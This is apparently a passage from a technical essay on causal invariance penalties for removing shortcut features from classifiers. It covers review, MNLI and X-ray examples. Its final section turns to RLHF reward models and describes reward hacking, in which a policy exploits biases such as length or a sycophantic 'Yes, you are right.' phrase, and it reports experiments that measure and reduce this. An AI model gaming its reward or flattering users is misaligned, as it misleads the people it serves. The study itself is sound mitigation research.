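Veitch and colleagues used BERT and Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery to test whether the penalties make a model less sensitive to Z. In an artificial version of the task, the label was whether the review gave four or five stars. They added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words, depending on Z, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in one case. The suffix matched the label in only 30% of the 13,315 training reviews, so a model could use it as a shortcut by predicting the opposite label. Swapping the suffixes gave perfect counterfactual examples for testing, which the model had not seen in training.

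People write reviews to explain the score they are giving, so these data are anti-causal, and the conditional penalty is the right one. At its best, the conditional penalty cut the share of predictions that changed with the suffix to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. The marginal penalty's best result was 2.8%. A strong enough marginal penalty also made the model more invariant, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

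Veitch and colleagues also ran a more natural test using sentiment, which is harder to alter than a suffix. They took Z to be a low or high star rating, as a proxy for sentiment, and used two labels on which sentiment plausibly has no causal effect. The causal-direction label was whether readers found the review helpful. They created confounding by setting different cut-offs on the number of helpful votes for positive and negative reviews. The anti-causal label was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, typically lack. They created an association between this label and sentiment by selecting which reviews to keep. To test the models, they replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa.

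The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps on both datasets, but on the anti-causal data the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than ordinary training did. These tests are good evidence because the altered reviews were not used to compute the penalty, unlike the rewrites for AutoACER, which were used in both training and evaluation. But the tests cover only one aspect of sentiment, because swapping adjectives leaves sarcasm, complaints and much else unchanged.

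The anti-causal badge data suggest why the wrong penalty can make a model depend on the badge. A model that uses only the words has an average output of 0.74 with a badge and 0.26 without one. The marginal penalty penalises the difference between these averages, which the model can remove by subtracting 0.48 from its score whenever a badge is present. It would then respond strongly to a badge it previously ignored, in the opposite direction to the association in the data.

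### When the right model has a large penalty

The original badge data are causal-direction data, so a developer might choose the marginal penalty. The ideal model again outputs A, which is 1 for praise and 0 otherwise. Deleting or adding a badge never changes this output, so the model's pair penalty is 0. But 90% of the reviews with a badge praise the film, and only 10% of those without one do. The model's average output therefore differs by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 between the two groups, which makes the marginal penalty large.

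The conditional penalty has the same fault. Among reviews labelled positive, 360 of the 370 with a badge praise the film (97%), compared with 40 of the 130 without one (31%). Among reviews labelled negative, the shares are 69% with a badge and 3% without. The gap is about 0.67 for either label.

A model that reads only praise and badge does no better than guessing if it reduces either penalty to zero. To meet the conditional requirement exactly, it must give every review the same output. The marginal requirement also allows an output that depends on whether praise and badge match, but half of the reviews are positive in either case.

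The derivation fails because it requires X_free to be statistically independent of Z, either overall or given the label. Here praise is part of X_free, since the badge doesn't influence it, but praise also causes the badge. A shared cause of praise and badge would create the same problem. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work and warn that the penalty will then discard more information than necessary. The archivist described earlier, who selected reviews by praise and badge, produces the same counts and therefore the same failure. Selecting by label and badge, as in the second variation above, does not cause this failure.

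Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule that covers this case. An invariant model must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | V for any set of covariates V that is valid for adjustment, meaning that the adjustment formula with V gives the correct effect of Z on the output. In the badge data, A is such a covariate. The ideal model always outputs 1 for the praising reviews and 0 for the others, so its penalty is zero when computed separately in each group. A model that reports the badge has a gap of 1 in both groups. This penalty distinguishes the right model from the shortcut, but it requires a record of A and depends on the 100 reviews where praise and badge disagree.

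Weighting can achieve the same result without splitting the data. *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) combines an MMD penalty with the kind of reweighting described earlier, which makes the label and the shortcut independent. In the anti-causal badge example, the model that reads only the words then outputs 0.5 on average with or without a badge, so even the marginal penalty is zero. In the original badge data, weights based on the label would still leave a gap of about 0.67. Weights that make praise and badge independent would remove the gap, but computing them again requires a record of the praise.

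Makar and colleagues also argue that such a penalty makes better use of limited data than ordinary regularisation, even when the data contain no shortcut. For example, in a linear model f(X) = w·X, if the kernel is the product of two outputs, MMD is |w·(μ₁ − μ₀)|, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average inputs with and without the feature. The penalty shrinks the weights only along the direction in which these averages differ, whereas ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight, including the useful ones. If Z is irrelevant, the penalty therefore removes one way of fitting noise without losing any signal.

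### Why independence does not limit individual changes

Even with the correct graph, independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans show how wide the gap can be in the simplest case, where a 0/1 output depends on a 0/1 feature Z and on whatever else varies between inputs. Each input then belongs to one of four types, with an output that is always 0, always 1, equal to Z or the opposite of Z.

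Suppose Z is unrelated to the type, and the output is 1 half the time for either value of Z. The output is then independent of Z, and all of the following mixtures fit the data.

| Always 0 | Always 1 | Copies Z | Reverses Z | Outputs that stay the same when Z changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The bottom row is the earlier example of two coins and XOR. In general, let p be the probability that the output is 0, and s the share of inputs whose output is always 0. Under independence, the "copies" and "reverses" types each have a share of p − s, so the share of unchanged outputs is 1 − 2p + 2s. When p = 0.5, s can be anything from 0 to 0.5, so the unchanged share can be anything from 0 to 1.

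The share of unchanged outputs has a narrower possible range when one output is rare. If a toxicity classifier flags 5% of comments under each value of Z, at least 90% of its decisions must stay the same when Z changes. But the other 10% could include every comment it flags. The 90% bound depends on flags being rare, because Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences alone implies any bound on the share of unchanged outputs.

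They add that among discrete causal models satisfying the required independences, those with exact invariance have "measure zero". In the example with p = 0.5, a continuous range of values for s fits the data and only s = 0.5 gives invariance, so a value drawn at random would almost certainly not give invariance. This is a weaker objection than the lack of a bound, because training doesn't draw models at random, and s = 0.499 would fail the exact definition while changing only 0.2% of outputs.

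The Amazon results show that training can produce a nearly invariant model. To satisfy independence while still using the suffix, BERT would have had to let the suffix shift its predictions in opposite directions on different reviews, with the shifts balancing so that the overall distributions stayed equal. Nothing in those data encouraged this, since a suffix means the same in every review.

Negation is different because its effect reverses from one sentence to another. In Eisenstein's balanced sentences about pizza, a model that understands negation is right every time, and its output is independent of negation both overall and given the label. Both independence penalties are therefore zero for this model, whereas a pair penalty would be large for every sentence, so the weaker requirement of independence is an advantage here.

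Fawkes and Evans show that in discrete models, an invariant function can almost never use an input that Z influences, which limits what any penalty could achieve. They write the invariance of a given function as a polynomial equation in the model's probabilities. A polynomial is either zero everywhere or zero almost nowhere, so finding one model in which the function is not invariant shows that the equation almost never holds. If the function uses an input influenced by Z, such a model is easy to construct by letting that input switch between two values that change the function's output.

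How much this matters for text depends on what counts as one input. If the badge and the words are separate variables, Z influences only the badge, and the model can use every word. If the whole review is a single variable, Z influences all of it, and by the theorem only constant functions are invariant. But if changing Z only adds or removes a badge, a model that ignores badges is also invariant. This case is one of the theorem's rare exceptions, since in "almost all" causal models Z would change the text in arbitrary ways. The result is therefore more worrying for features like the X-ray scanner discussed earlier.

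### An assumption that buys a guarantee

Fawkes and Evans show that a weaker kind of invariance can be guaranteed. If V is valid for adjustment, f(X) ⊥ Z | V holds exactly when the distributions are equal within each group with the same V. The reasoning is the same as for strong ignorability.

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, extend this to groups defined by more information, including variables that Z itself influences. Let L stand for those variables and V for covariates that are valid for adjustment. Their theorem states that if

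f(X) ⊥ (Z, L) | V,

then for cases with any given observed values, the distribution of the output would be the same whatever value Z were set to.

The theorem requires a known causal graph and two assumptions about L. First, the recorded variables must include all the direct causes of L apart from its own random noise. Second, given those causes, each observed value of L must correspond to exactly one value of the noise. Suppose L = 2Z + noise, and a case has Z = 1 and L = 5. The noise must be 3, so L would have been 3 if Z had been 0. In Fawkes and Evans's example, by contrast, an output of 1 with Z = 1 could come from an input whose output is always 1 or from one whose output always equals Z, and the data are consistent with both. The second assumption rules out this ambiguity. Additive noise, a common modelling choice, satisfies it, but an earlier version of the paper calls the assumption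 strong and untestable.

The condition on the output is also strict. If the model's only inputs are Z, L and V, its output can be independent of Z and L given V only if it does not use Z or L at all. A model trained on V alone would meet this condition without any penalty. So in practice the method can help only by partly reducing the dependence, and the theorem gives no exact guarantee for that case.

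The method, Counterfactually Invariant Prediction (CIP), adds λ times a kernel measure of conditional dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt Conditional Independence Criterion (HSCIC), to the ordinary loss. At each value of V, HSCIC is the MMD between the actual joint distribution of the output and (Z, L) and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. With a suitable kernel, this distance is zero only under conditional independence. Unlike the penalties of Veitch and colleagues, HSCIC can handle continuous or high-dimensional features.

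Quinzan and colleagues suggest choosing λ by first training a model without the penalty and deciding how much of its accuracy to give up (5%, for example). The developer then searches for the largest λ that stays within that limit. This procedure uses validation accuracy to limit the loss of accuracy, not to judge whether the model still relies on the shortcut.

To measure invariance directly, they set Z to many values for each case and average the variance of the resulting outputs. This requires knowing the true data-generating process, so it works only on simulated or partly simulated data. On one simulated dataset, the variance and HSCIC fell together as λ increased. The penalty also worked when Z had 10 or 50 dimensions, and on simple images where Z was an object's horizontal position. In the two text settings of Veitch and colleagues, it did about as well as the penalties Veitch and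 colleagues proposed, even with confounding that the theorem excludes.

The most realistic test used census data to predict whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. Z was gender and age, and L included education, occupation and working hours. When λ was large enough to make the output nearly invariant, the model was about as accurate as one trained only on inputs that gender and age do not influence, as expected from the argument above. On simulated data, however, CIP was more accurate than such a model and still nearly invariant. The census result also depends on counterfactuals from an estimated causal model, because nobody can observe what education a person would have had if they had been born another sex.

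### Continuous features and small batches

HSCIC takes a lot of computation to estimate. It requires predicting functions of the output, of (Z, L) and of both together from V, and the predictions that involve the output become outdated whenever the model changes. Quinzan and colleagues report that the penalty makes training between two and several hundred times slower, although approximations can reduce this. HSCIC is also hard to estimate from small batches, because a few dozen examples give little information about how the output and the feature vary together at each value of a continuous label.

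Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid most of this work with a measure called CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance). It applies to the network's internal representation φ(X). If the representation is independent of Z given Y, so is any output computed from it. The method uses a known mathematical result that φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y holds exactly when

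E[g(φ(X)) × (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite mean squares. The part in round brackets is a residual, what remains of h after predicting it from the label. The residual doesn't involve the model, so a program can learn to compute it once, before training, from a separate set of examples. Each training step then only has to measure the covariance between the representation and the residuals.

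In the anti-causal badge data, h can be the badge Z itself. The expected value of Z is 0.9 for authors who liked the film and 0.1 for the others, so an author who liked the film has a residual of 0.1 with a badge and −0.9 without one. The residuals average zero for each label, so a representation that depends only on the author's opinion has zero covariance with them. If φ(X) is the badge, the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. CIRCE uses kernels to measure such covariances for a rich set of functions at once, and with suitable kernels it is zero only if conditional independence holds.

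Pogodin and colleagues count three times as many regressions for HSCIC as for CIRCE, and HSCIC must repeat two of them in every batch. In their experiments, CIRCE outperformed earlier methods on the simulated tasks of Quinzan and colleagues and on image tasks with a "cheat" variable that the model should not use. Part of the error in CIRCE's estimate still comes from the initial regression. In a favourable case, that part shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of separate examples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

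*DISCO* (2025) instead measures conditional dependence with conditional distance correlation. It also argues that, under its assumed causal graph, if the output is independent of the recorded confounders and intermediate variables given the label, none of the association between label and output passes through those variables. As with the other penalties, this conclusion depends on the graph being correct.

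## What the penalty gains and costs when the data change

A penalty usually lowers accuracy on data like the training set, because the shortcut predicts the label there. It helps when the association between Z and Y changes. In the anti-causal badge data, where the label is the author's own opinion, the most accurate model predicts from the badge and is right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a model that uses only the words. If another website reverses the badge policy, the first model's accuracy falls to 10% and the second model's stays at 80%.

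### Which changes the theory covers

Veitch and colleagues call two settings "causally compatible" if they share the same causal graph and the same label frequencies. They may differ in the distribution of an unrecorded common cause of Y and Z, or in the rule that selects cases. For example, books may be rare in the training reviews and common in later ones. The label frequencies must match because changing them alters a model's average loss even when Z is not involved.

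Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe a classifier that detects discussions of a patient's goals of care in clinical notes. It is trained on notes from palliative care specialists, which contain many such discussions, and notes from emergency admissions, which contain few. If the specialists begin screening patients at random and the emergency department opens a care planning unit, this difference shrinks or reverses. A classifier that relies on the specialists' style will then find too many discussions in their notes and too few in the others.

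### Why the best invariant model stays the best

Veitch and colleagues proved that the counterfactually invariant model with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant model in every causally compatible setting. The loss must be squared error or cross-entropy, and one of these conditions must hold:

- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal-direction, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
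- The data are causal-direction, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of the input and the confounder on the label add together.

As before, an association is purely spurious if, once we know Z and X_free (the part of the input that Z does not influence), the rest of the input does not help predict Y (Y ⊥ X | X_free, Z).

An invariant model can use only X_free, so its best output under either loss is E[Y | X_free]. The proof must show that this average is the same in every compatible setting. In anti-causal data, the average follows by Bayes' rule from P(X_free | Y) and P(Y). The causal graph fixes P(X_free | Y), and the definition of a compatible setting fixes P(Y).

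The confounded case is harder because the confounder U affects the label directly. Suppose Y = g(X_free) + h(U) + noise. Since U is independent of X_free, E[Y | X_free] = g(X_free) + E[h(U)]. The distribution of U may change, but E[h(U)] does not, because it equals E[Y] − E[g(X_free)] and neither term changes.

Without additivity, the invariant model that predicts best on the training data can predict worst after the data change. Suppose that Y is whether readers find a review helpful, and that half the reviews on each of two websites are long. On the first website, readers find 80% of long reviews and 20% of short ones helpful. On the second, they find 20% of long reviews and 80% of short ones helpful. Half of the reviews on each website are helpful, so any mix of the two has the same label frequencies. If 90% of the training reviews come from the first website, 74% of the long ones are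 helpful. If only 10% of later reviews come from that website, 26% of the long ones are helpful. A model that learned to favour long reviews would then be wrong most of the time, even if it ignored Z completely.

A model can have stable accuracy across settings without being counterfactually invariant, since it may still respond to Z on individual inputs. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* that if f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the model's expected loss is the same in every setting with the same P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z). For each label, the outputs then have the same distribution whatever Z is, so the mix of Z values doesn't affect the loss. The assumption that P(X | Y, Z) stays fixed suits anti-causal data and selection by label and feature. It generally fails for confounded data in the causal direction, where a change in the confounder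 alters which texts go with each label.

### When invariance is the best worst-case choice

The theorem compares invariant models only with one another. A developer who knows nothing about the new setting except that it is causally compatible might prefer the model with the lowest loss in the worst such setting, whether or not it is invariant. Veitch and colleagues proved that this model is also the best invariant model if the earlier conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and Y and Z satisfy a form of overlap, meaning that every value of Z that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

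In the badge example, any model that does better by using the badge when it matches the author's opinion does worse when the badge and the opinion disagree, and selecting the right reviews can make disagreement common. This argument would fail if no negative review had a badge, because no selection of reviews could then make the badge a sign of a negative opinion.

Veitch and colleagues also give a counterexample for associations that aren't purely spurious. Y and Z are each 0 or 1, and the only input is X = AND(Y, Z), which is 1 only when both are 1. For instance, Y could be whether a patient has a disease, Z whether the hospital runs a certain test, and X whether the record contains a positive result. For a patient with the disease, changing Z from 1 to 0 changes X from 1 to 0. An invariant model must therefore be constant, giving the same output for both values of X.

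But a positive result proves that the patient has the disease, at every hospital. If half the patients have it, a constant prediction is right 50% of the time. A model that predicts disease only after a positive result is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × P(Z = 1 | Y = 1). This is 75% if half of the patients with the disease are tested, and it never falls below 50%. In this example, invariance therefore lowers accuracy in almost every setting and never raises it. This is a simple case of the limit that Fawkes and Evans proved for inputs that Z influences.

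### Reviews, sentence pairs and X-rays after a shift

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on the two Amazon tasks described earlier, where Z is a review's sentiment and Y is either its helpfulness (causal-direction) or the product's category tag (anti-causal). Z and Y matched in 30% of training reviews, so a model that always predicted the opposite of Z would be right 70% of the time. The share of matches in the test sets went as high as 80%, and at that level the same rule would be right only 20% of the time.

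Models trained without a penalty became much less accurate as the association reversed. In the causal-direction task, their accuracy was below chance when 80% of reviews matched. Models trained with the penalty that suited the causal graph were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set but more accurate after the shift. The sentiment-dependent cut-off on helpful votes probably doesn't add the same amount to every review's chance of being labelled helpful, so the penalty seems to work despite some departure from additivity.

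On MNLI, where Z is the presence of a negation word, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty gave no improvement. When λ was too large, the model returned the same label for every input, which made worst-group accuracy zero. A constant output is independent of everything, so its penalty is zero. If λ is large enough, eliminating the penalty lowers the training objective more than the wrong predictions raise it.

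Yi and colleagues also tested a penalty on MNLI. Theirs grows with the difference in average loss between values of Z within each label.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling all groups equally | 79.3% | 78.2% | 71.8% |
| Minimising loss in the worst group | 81.3% | 82.0% | 77.6% |
| Penalty on loss differences | 81.5% | 82.6% | 78.6% |

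The penalty clearly beat equal sampling, but its lead over minimising the worst group's loss was only a point.

Tan and colleagues' results are less favourable. They compared 18 training methods on three text collections, each drawn from two sources. In training, the positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, and the main test reversed this. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the collections, was 0.57 for ordinary training and 0.58 for an MMD penalty. An adversarial penalty that takes the label into account scored 0.56. Discarding examples until label and source were unrelated gave 0.65.

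Balancing the data isn't always safe either. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that in many causal graphs, balancing fails to selectively remove the unwanted dependence, and that it can interfere with a penalty.

The two remedies can work well together when the graph permits using both. Makar and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the suspected feature. In the training data, 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

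| Training | Same association as in training | No association |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss with weight decay | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD penalty without reweighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Reweighting and MMD penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Adding the penalty to reweighting raised performance by six points after the shift and lowered it by one point before the shift. A model trained with the penalty alone was about as robust as one trained with reweighting alone, but much less accurate on data like the training set. As in the badge data, the penalty without reweighting discourages the difference in average output that accurate predictions produce.

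### How a penalty suppresses useful features

In *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examined a related drawback in linear models with three kinds of input: known causes of the label (C), unknown causes (U), and shortcuts (S). A pre-trained network supplies U and S mixed together, so the developer can't simply delete S. The penalties apply to the model's weights, not to its outputs on counterfactual pairs.

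An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. Suppose it covers only the weights on U and S, and v is the variance that C leaves unexplained in some combination of these inputs. The penalty multiplies the weight on that combination by v/(v + λ), whether the combination is a cause or a shortcut. With λ = 0.1, a useful combination with v = 0.1 loses half its weight, while a shortcut with v = 1 loses only 9%.

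Hong and colleagues conclude from this formula that an L2 penalty never increases the weight on a shortcut. But the proof covers combinations of features, not each feature separately, and one of their own experiments contradicts the conclusion. In that experiment,

Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ and S = −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂,

so Y is also exactly 4C₁ + S. In the test data, S is random. After standardisation, S needs a weight of about 2.3 to replace U₁ and U₂, whose weights are 1 and 2. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is 3 for the true causes and 2.3 for the shortcut, so it favours the shortcut. An L2 penalty is 5 for the true causes, 5.25 for the shortcut and about 2.6 for an even split, so it favours the split. Both penalties increased the model's response to S, as this arithmetic suggests.

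Hong and colleagues also derive conditions for removing a shortcut completely. They consider one known cause C, one unknown cause U and a shortcut S = aC + bU, with a penalty on all three weights.

- **L1.** When all the coefficients are positive, the condition is a + b ≤ 1. One unit of weight on S replaces a units on C and b units on U, so the shortcut must not save more weight than it uses.
- **L2.** The condition in their derivation simplifies to aβ_C + bβ_U = 0, where the β's are the true weights. If C and U are standardised and uncorrelated, this means that S doesn't predict the label at all, so there is no shortcut to remove.
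- **Causal effect.** This penalty divides each squared weight by the feature's estimated effect on the label. The weight on S approaches zero as its estimated effect does.

They add that standardising the features makes a + b equal 1, which would satisfy the L1 condition. But a + b equals 1 only if C and U are perfectly correlated. If they are uncorrelated, a² + b² equals 1 instead. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, for example, a + b is 1.4 and the L1 penalty favours the shortcut.

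Another simulation varied the correlation between S and the unknown causes. The table shows mean squared error on test data where S was random.

| Correlation of S with U in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

The L2 penalty was worse than no penalty at correlations of 0.15 and above. Training error did not reveal this, because it was nearly zero in every case. The causal-effect penalty worked in every case, but Hong and colleagues set its weights by hand, using their knowledge of which feature was the shortcut. The result therefore shows what the penalty can do when the effect estimates are correct, and getting correct estimates is the hard part in practice.

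In a modified version of MNLI, negation indicated contradiction in training and entailment in testing. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weights on the negation features but made the predictions worse. On coloured digits, where the known features were almost sufficient for the task, a suitable penalty strength removed the shortcut without making the predictions worse.

A pair penalty avoids the problem if the edits that create the pairs change S alone, because U then stays the same and the model isn't penalized for relying on it. If the edits also change U, the penalty suppresses reliance on U as well.

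### Choosing λ without data from the new setting

Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing λ because it favours values that are too small. Using invariance alone favours values that are too large, because a model that gives the same output for every input passes every test of invariance.

Makar and colleagues use both criteria to choose a model. They first compute the reweighted MMD on several validation sets and discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, in the statistical sense. They then choose the most accurate of the remaining models. In their experiments on photographs of birds, this procedure selected more robust models than choosing by accuracy alone. However, real dependence is hard to detect with a small validation set, so the first step then leaves too many models.

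A developer can also estimate a model's accuracy under associations between Z and the label that haven't occurred yet. Suppose there are two equally common labels, P(X | Y, Z) stays fixed, and Z matches the label in a share γ of cases for each label. If the model's accuracy is a on matching cases and b on the others, its overall accuracy is γa + (1 − γ)b. The developer can measure a and b on ordinary validation data and then vary γ.

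| Model | a | b | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92% | 60% | 89% | 76% | 63% |
| With penalty | 85% | 80% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

In this invented example, the penalty is worthwhile if γ is likely to fall below about 0.74. Choosing λ then requires judging how far the association could move, and the training data can't show that.

Similarly, Tan and colleagues resample test data to produce different associations. On their three collections, the strength of the association explained between 86% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on data like the training set did not reliably predict accuracy after the shift.

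Yi and colleagues' theory bounds the change in loss without a guess about γ. For each label, the developer finds the largest difference in average loss between two values of Z, then averages these differences over the labels. Apart from sampling error, the loss in any covered setting differs from the training loss by at most this average. For the model that follows the badge, the bound on the change in error rate is 1, and the actual change when the policy reverses is 0.8. For the model that uses only the words, both are 0.

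All of these methods need enough validation cases that break the association. Delzer and Bender (2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*) compared correction methods for image classifiers under strong associations and found that a shortage of such cases made model selection and tuning unreliable. With only ten such cases in a validation set, one changed prediction moves b by 10 percentage points.

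### Changes the penalty does not address

A change in label frequencies can alter the best prediction even for a model that ignores Z. In the badge example, a review whose words praise the film has an 80% chance of coming from an author who liked it. If only 10% of authors like the film, that chance falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. The model should then predict a negative opinion even when the words are positive, but an unchanged model will still predict a positive one.

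New content is a separate problem because a classifier trained on film reviews may not have learned the words people use to praise a restaurant, and removing its reliance on badges doesn't teach it those words. A penalty on badges also doesn't stop the model from using another shortcut, such as a reviewer's username. Tan and colleagues likewise distinguish changes in the association between source and label from the addition of notes from a new source.

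The meaning of the label can also change. If annotators start to count lukewarm reviews as positive, the correct label for those reviews changes even though the text doesn't. If the website tells annotators to take badges into account, the badge has a real effect on the label, and a penalty that keeps the model from responding to it will make the model less accurate.

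## Applying the method to reward models for language models

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response as its input X and outputs a single number f(X), the response's score. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model, called the policy, writes new responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise its average score.

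The usual training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It puts the probability that people prefer one response to another at σ(m), where m is the first reward minus the second and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If X⁺ is the preferred response and X⁻ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(f(X⁺) − f(X⁻)).

A margin of 2 in the right direction corresponds to a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13. The same margin in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13.

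The reward model can lower this loss by using any feature that tends to accompany the preferred response. Annotators may take length, neat formatting or a confident tone as signs of quality, and they may like responses that agree with the user. The reward model then learns to give higher scores for these features themselves.

A classifier's shortcut does harm when the data happen to change, but training a policy on a reward model itself changes the data. Suppose the phrase "You're right" adds 0.2 to the reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with the phrase beats an otherwise equal one only 55% of the time, so the bias hardly affects accuracy on preference pairs. But RLHF typically maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each response's original probability by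 a factor proportional to exp(f(X)/β), where f(X) is the reward. With β = 0.05, a policy that started out using the phrase in 10% of its responses would end up using it in 86%. Researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking.

### What changes when the label is a comparison

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so a bonus that both responses receive cancels out. If the suspected feature Z is bullet points, a developer can't detect a fixed bonus for them by comparing the rewards of two responses that both use them. To measure the model's reliance on Z, the developer can change Z in one response, hold the other fixed and see how much the difference changes.

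The Bradley–Terry loss also leaves the overall level of reward for each prompt undetermined, so an independence penalty can fall to zero while the reward still depends on length. Suppose half the prompts ask for brief facts and each have a 100-word and a 200-word answer, the other half ask for essays and each have a 400-word and a 500-word answer, and the reward is the word count divided by 100. A penalty that compares answers below and above 300 words finds rewards of 1 and 2 in one group and 4 and 5 in the other. Subtracting 3 from every essay's reward brings the penalty to zero without changing the loss, and the longer answer to each prompt still scores one point higher. A penalty with narrower length groups would detect this dependence.

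Finally, some features suspected of being shortcuts should still earn some reward. Extra length, for example, can be useful detail or padding, and a penalty on length as a whole discourages both.

### Independence penalties on rewards

*Beyond Reward Hacking* applies the independence penalties of Veitch and colleagues to rewards. It uses no counterfactual pairs, on the grounds that it is very hard to write the 50-word response that corresponds to a given 100-word one. Instead, it sorts responses into groups by Z, such as ranges of length, and penalises differences between the groups' rewards:

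average Bradley–Terry loss + λ × Σ MMD(rewards in group m, rewards in group m′),

where MMD is the distance between distributions described earlier and the sum covers all pairs of groups. The unconditional version compares all responses. The conditional version compares preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones.

The paper derives the unconditional penalty from its causal graph, but the conditional penalty did better in its test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20% probability. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3 8B and used it to train a policy with PPO. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled responses for 92.67% of test prompts. The unconditional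 penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%. Because the researchers had added the phrase according to the label, only the conditional penalty is zero for an ideal reward model, as in the anti-causal badge data.

The figures are weaker evidence than they look. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses, independently each time, would produce it in all 50 samples on only about 22% of prompts, so the phrase may still have been very common under the conditional penalty. In the prompts as printed, the user also suggests the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The test measures a verbal habit, and a separate test would be needed to measure how readily a policy endorses false claims.

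Another experiment turned review classification into a preference task in which the correct label was the preferred response. The researchers selected the data so that all positive reviews mentioned a particular concept, such as price. The table shows the results for two of the nine concepts after PPO. A bias of zero means that mentioning the concept doesn't make the policy more likely to choose either label.

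| Concept | Reward model | Accuracy with concept | Accuracy without it | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (Yelp) | Ordinary | 71.5% | 59.3% | 18.9 |
| Price (Yelp) | Unconditional penalty | 98.4% | 94.4% | 6.9 |
| Price (Yelp) | Conditional penalty | 99.0% | 97.2% | 0.5 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | Ordinary | 75.8% | 69.9% | 20.1 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | Unconditional penalty | 89.5% | 85.3% | 12.4 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | Conditional penalty | 56.4% | 58.0% | 8.0 |

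On Yelp, the conditional penalty nearly removed the bias and greatly improved accuracy. On IMDB, it had the lowest bias but was only slightly more accurate than guessing, which has no bias. The unconditional penalty gave a better compromise between bias and accuracy on IMDB.

The same method can handle features with many values. For demographic terms, the researchers used 60 groups, and the unconditional penalty roughly halved an average discrimination score, from 0.121 to 0.058. For length, a larger λ made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. This shows that the preference for length weakened, but not at what point the penalty starts to reduce the reward for useful detail.

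### Counterfactual answers along causal rubrics

An independence penalty requires someone to name the shortcut. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the opposite end and specify what deserves reward. Their method, Crome, adds new pairs to the preference data in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that should decide the preference, such as factuality and relevance.
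2. It rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of these qualities. The rewrite and the original form a new pair, in which the better answer is known.
3. A program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so the pair counts as a tie.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and training keeps those it gets wrong or is unsure about.

Original and rewritten pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. For a tie with margin m, the added loss is

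λ × −½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. (The paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which would favour large margins, but its description makes the intention clear.) For small margins, the expression after λ is approximately log 2 + m²/8, so each tie acts as a squared pair penalty.

The rewrites in step 2 have the same weakness as the label-flipping edits described earlier. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model could learn to reward the length. The ties are meant to prevent this by presenting the same two answers, with the same difference in length, as equally good responses to another question. But a reward model that gave credit for length only when the answer was relevant would score every tie correctly and still reward padding.

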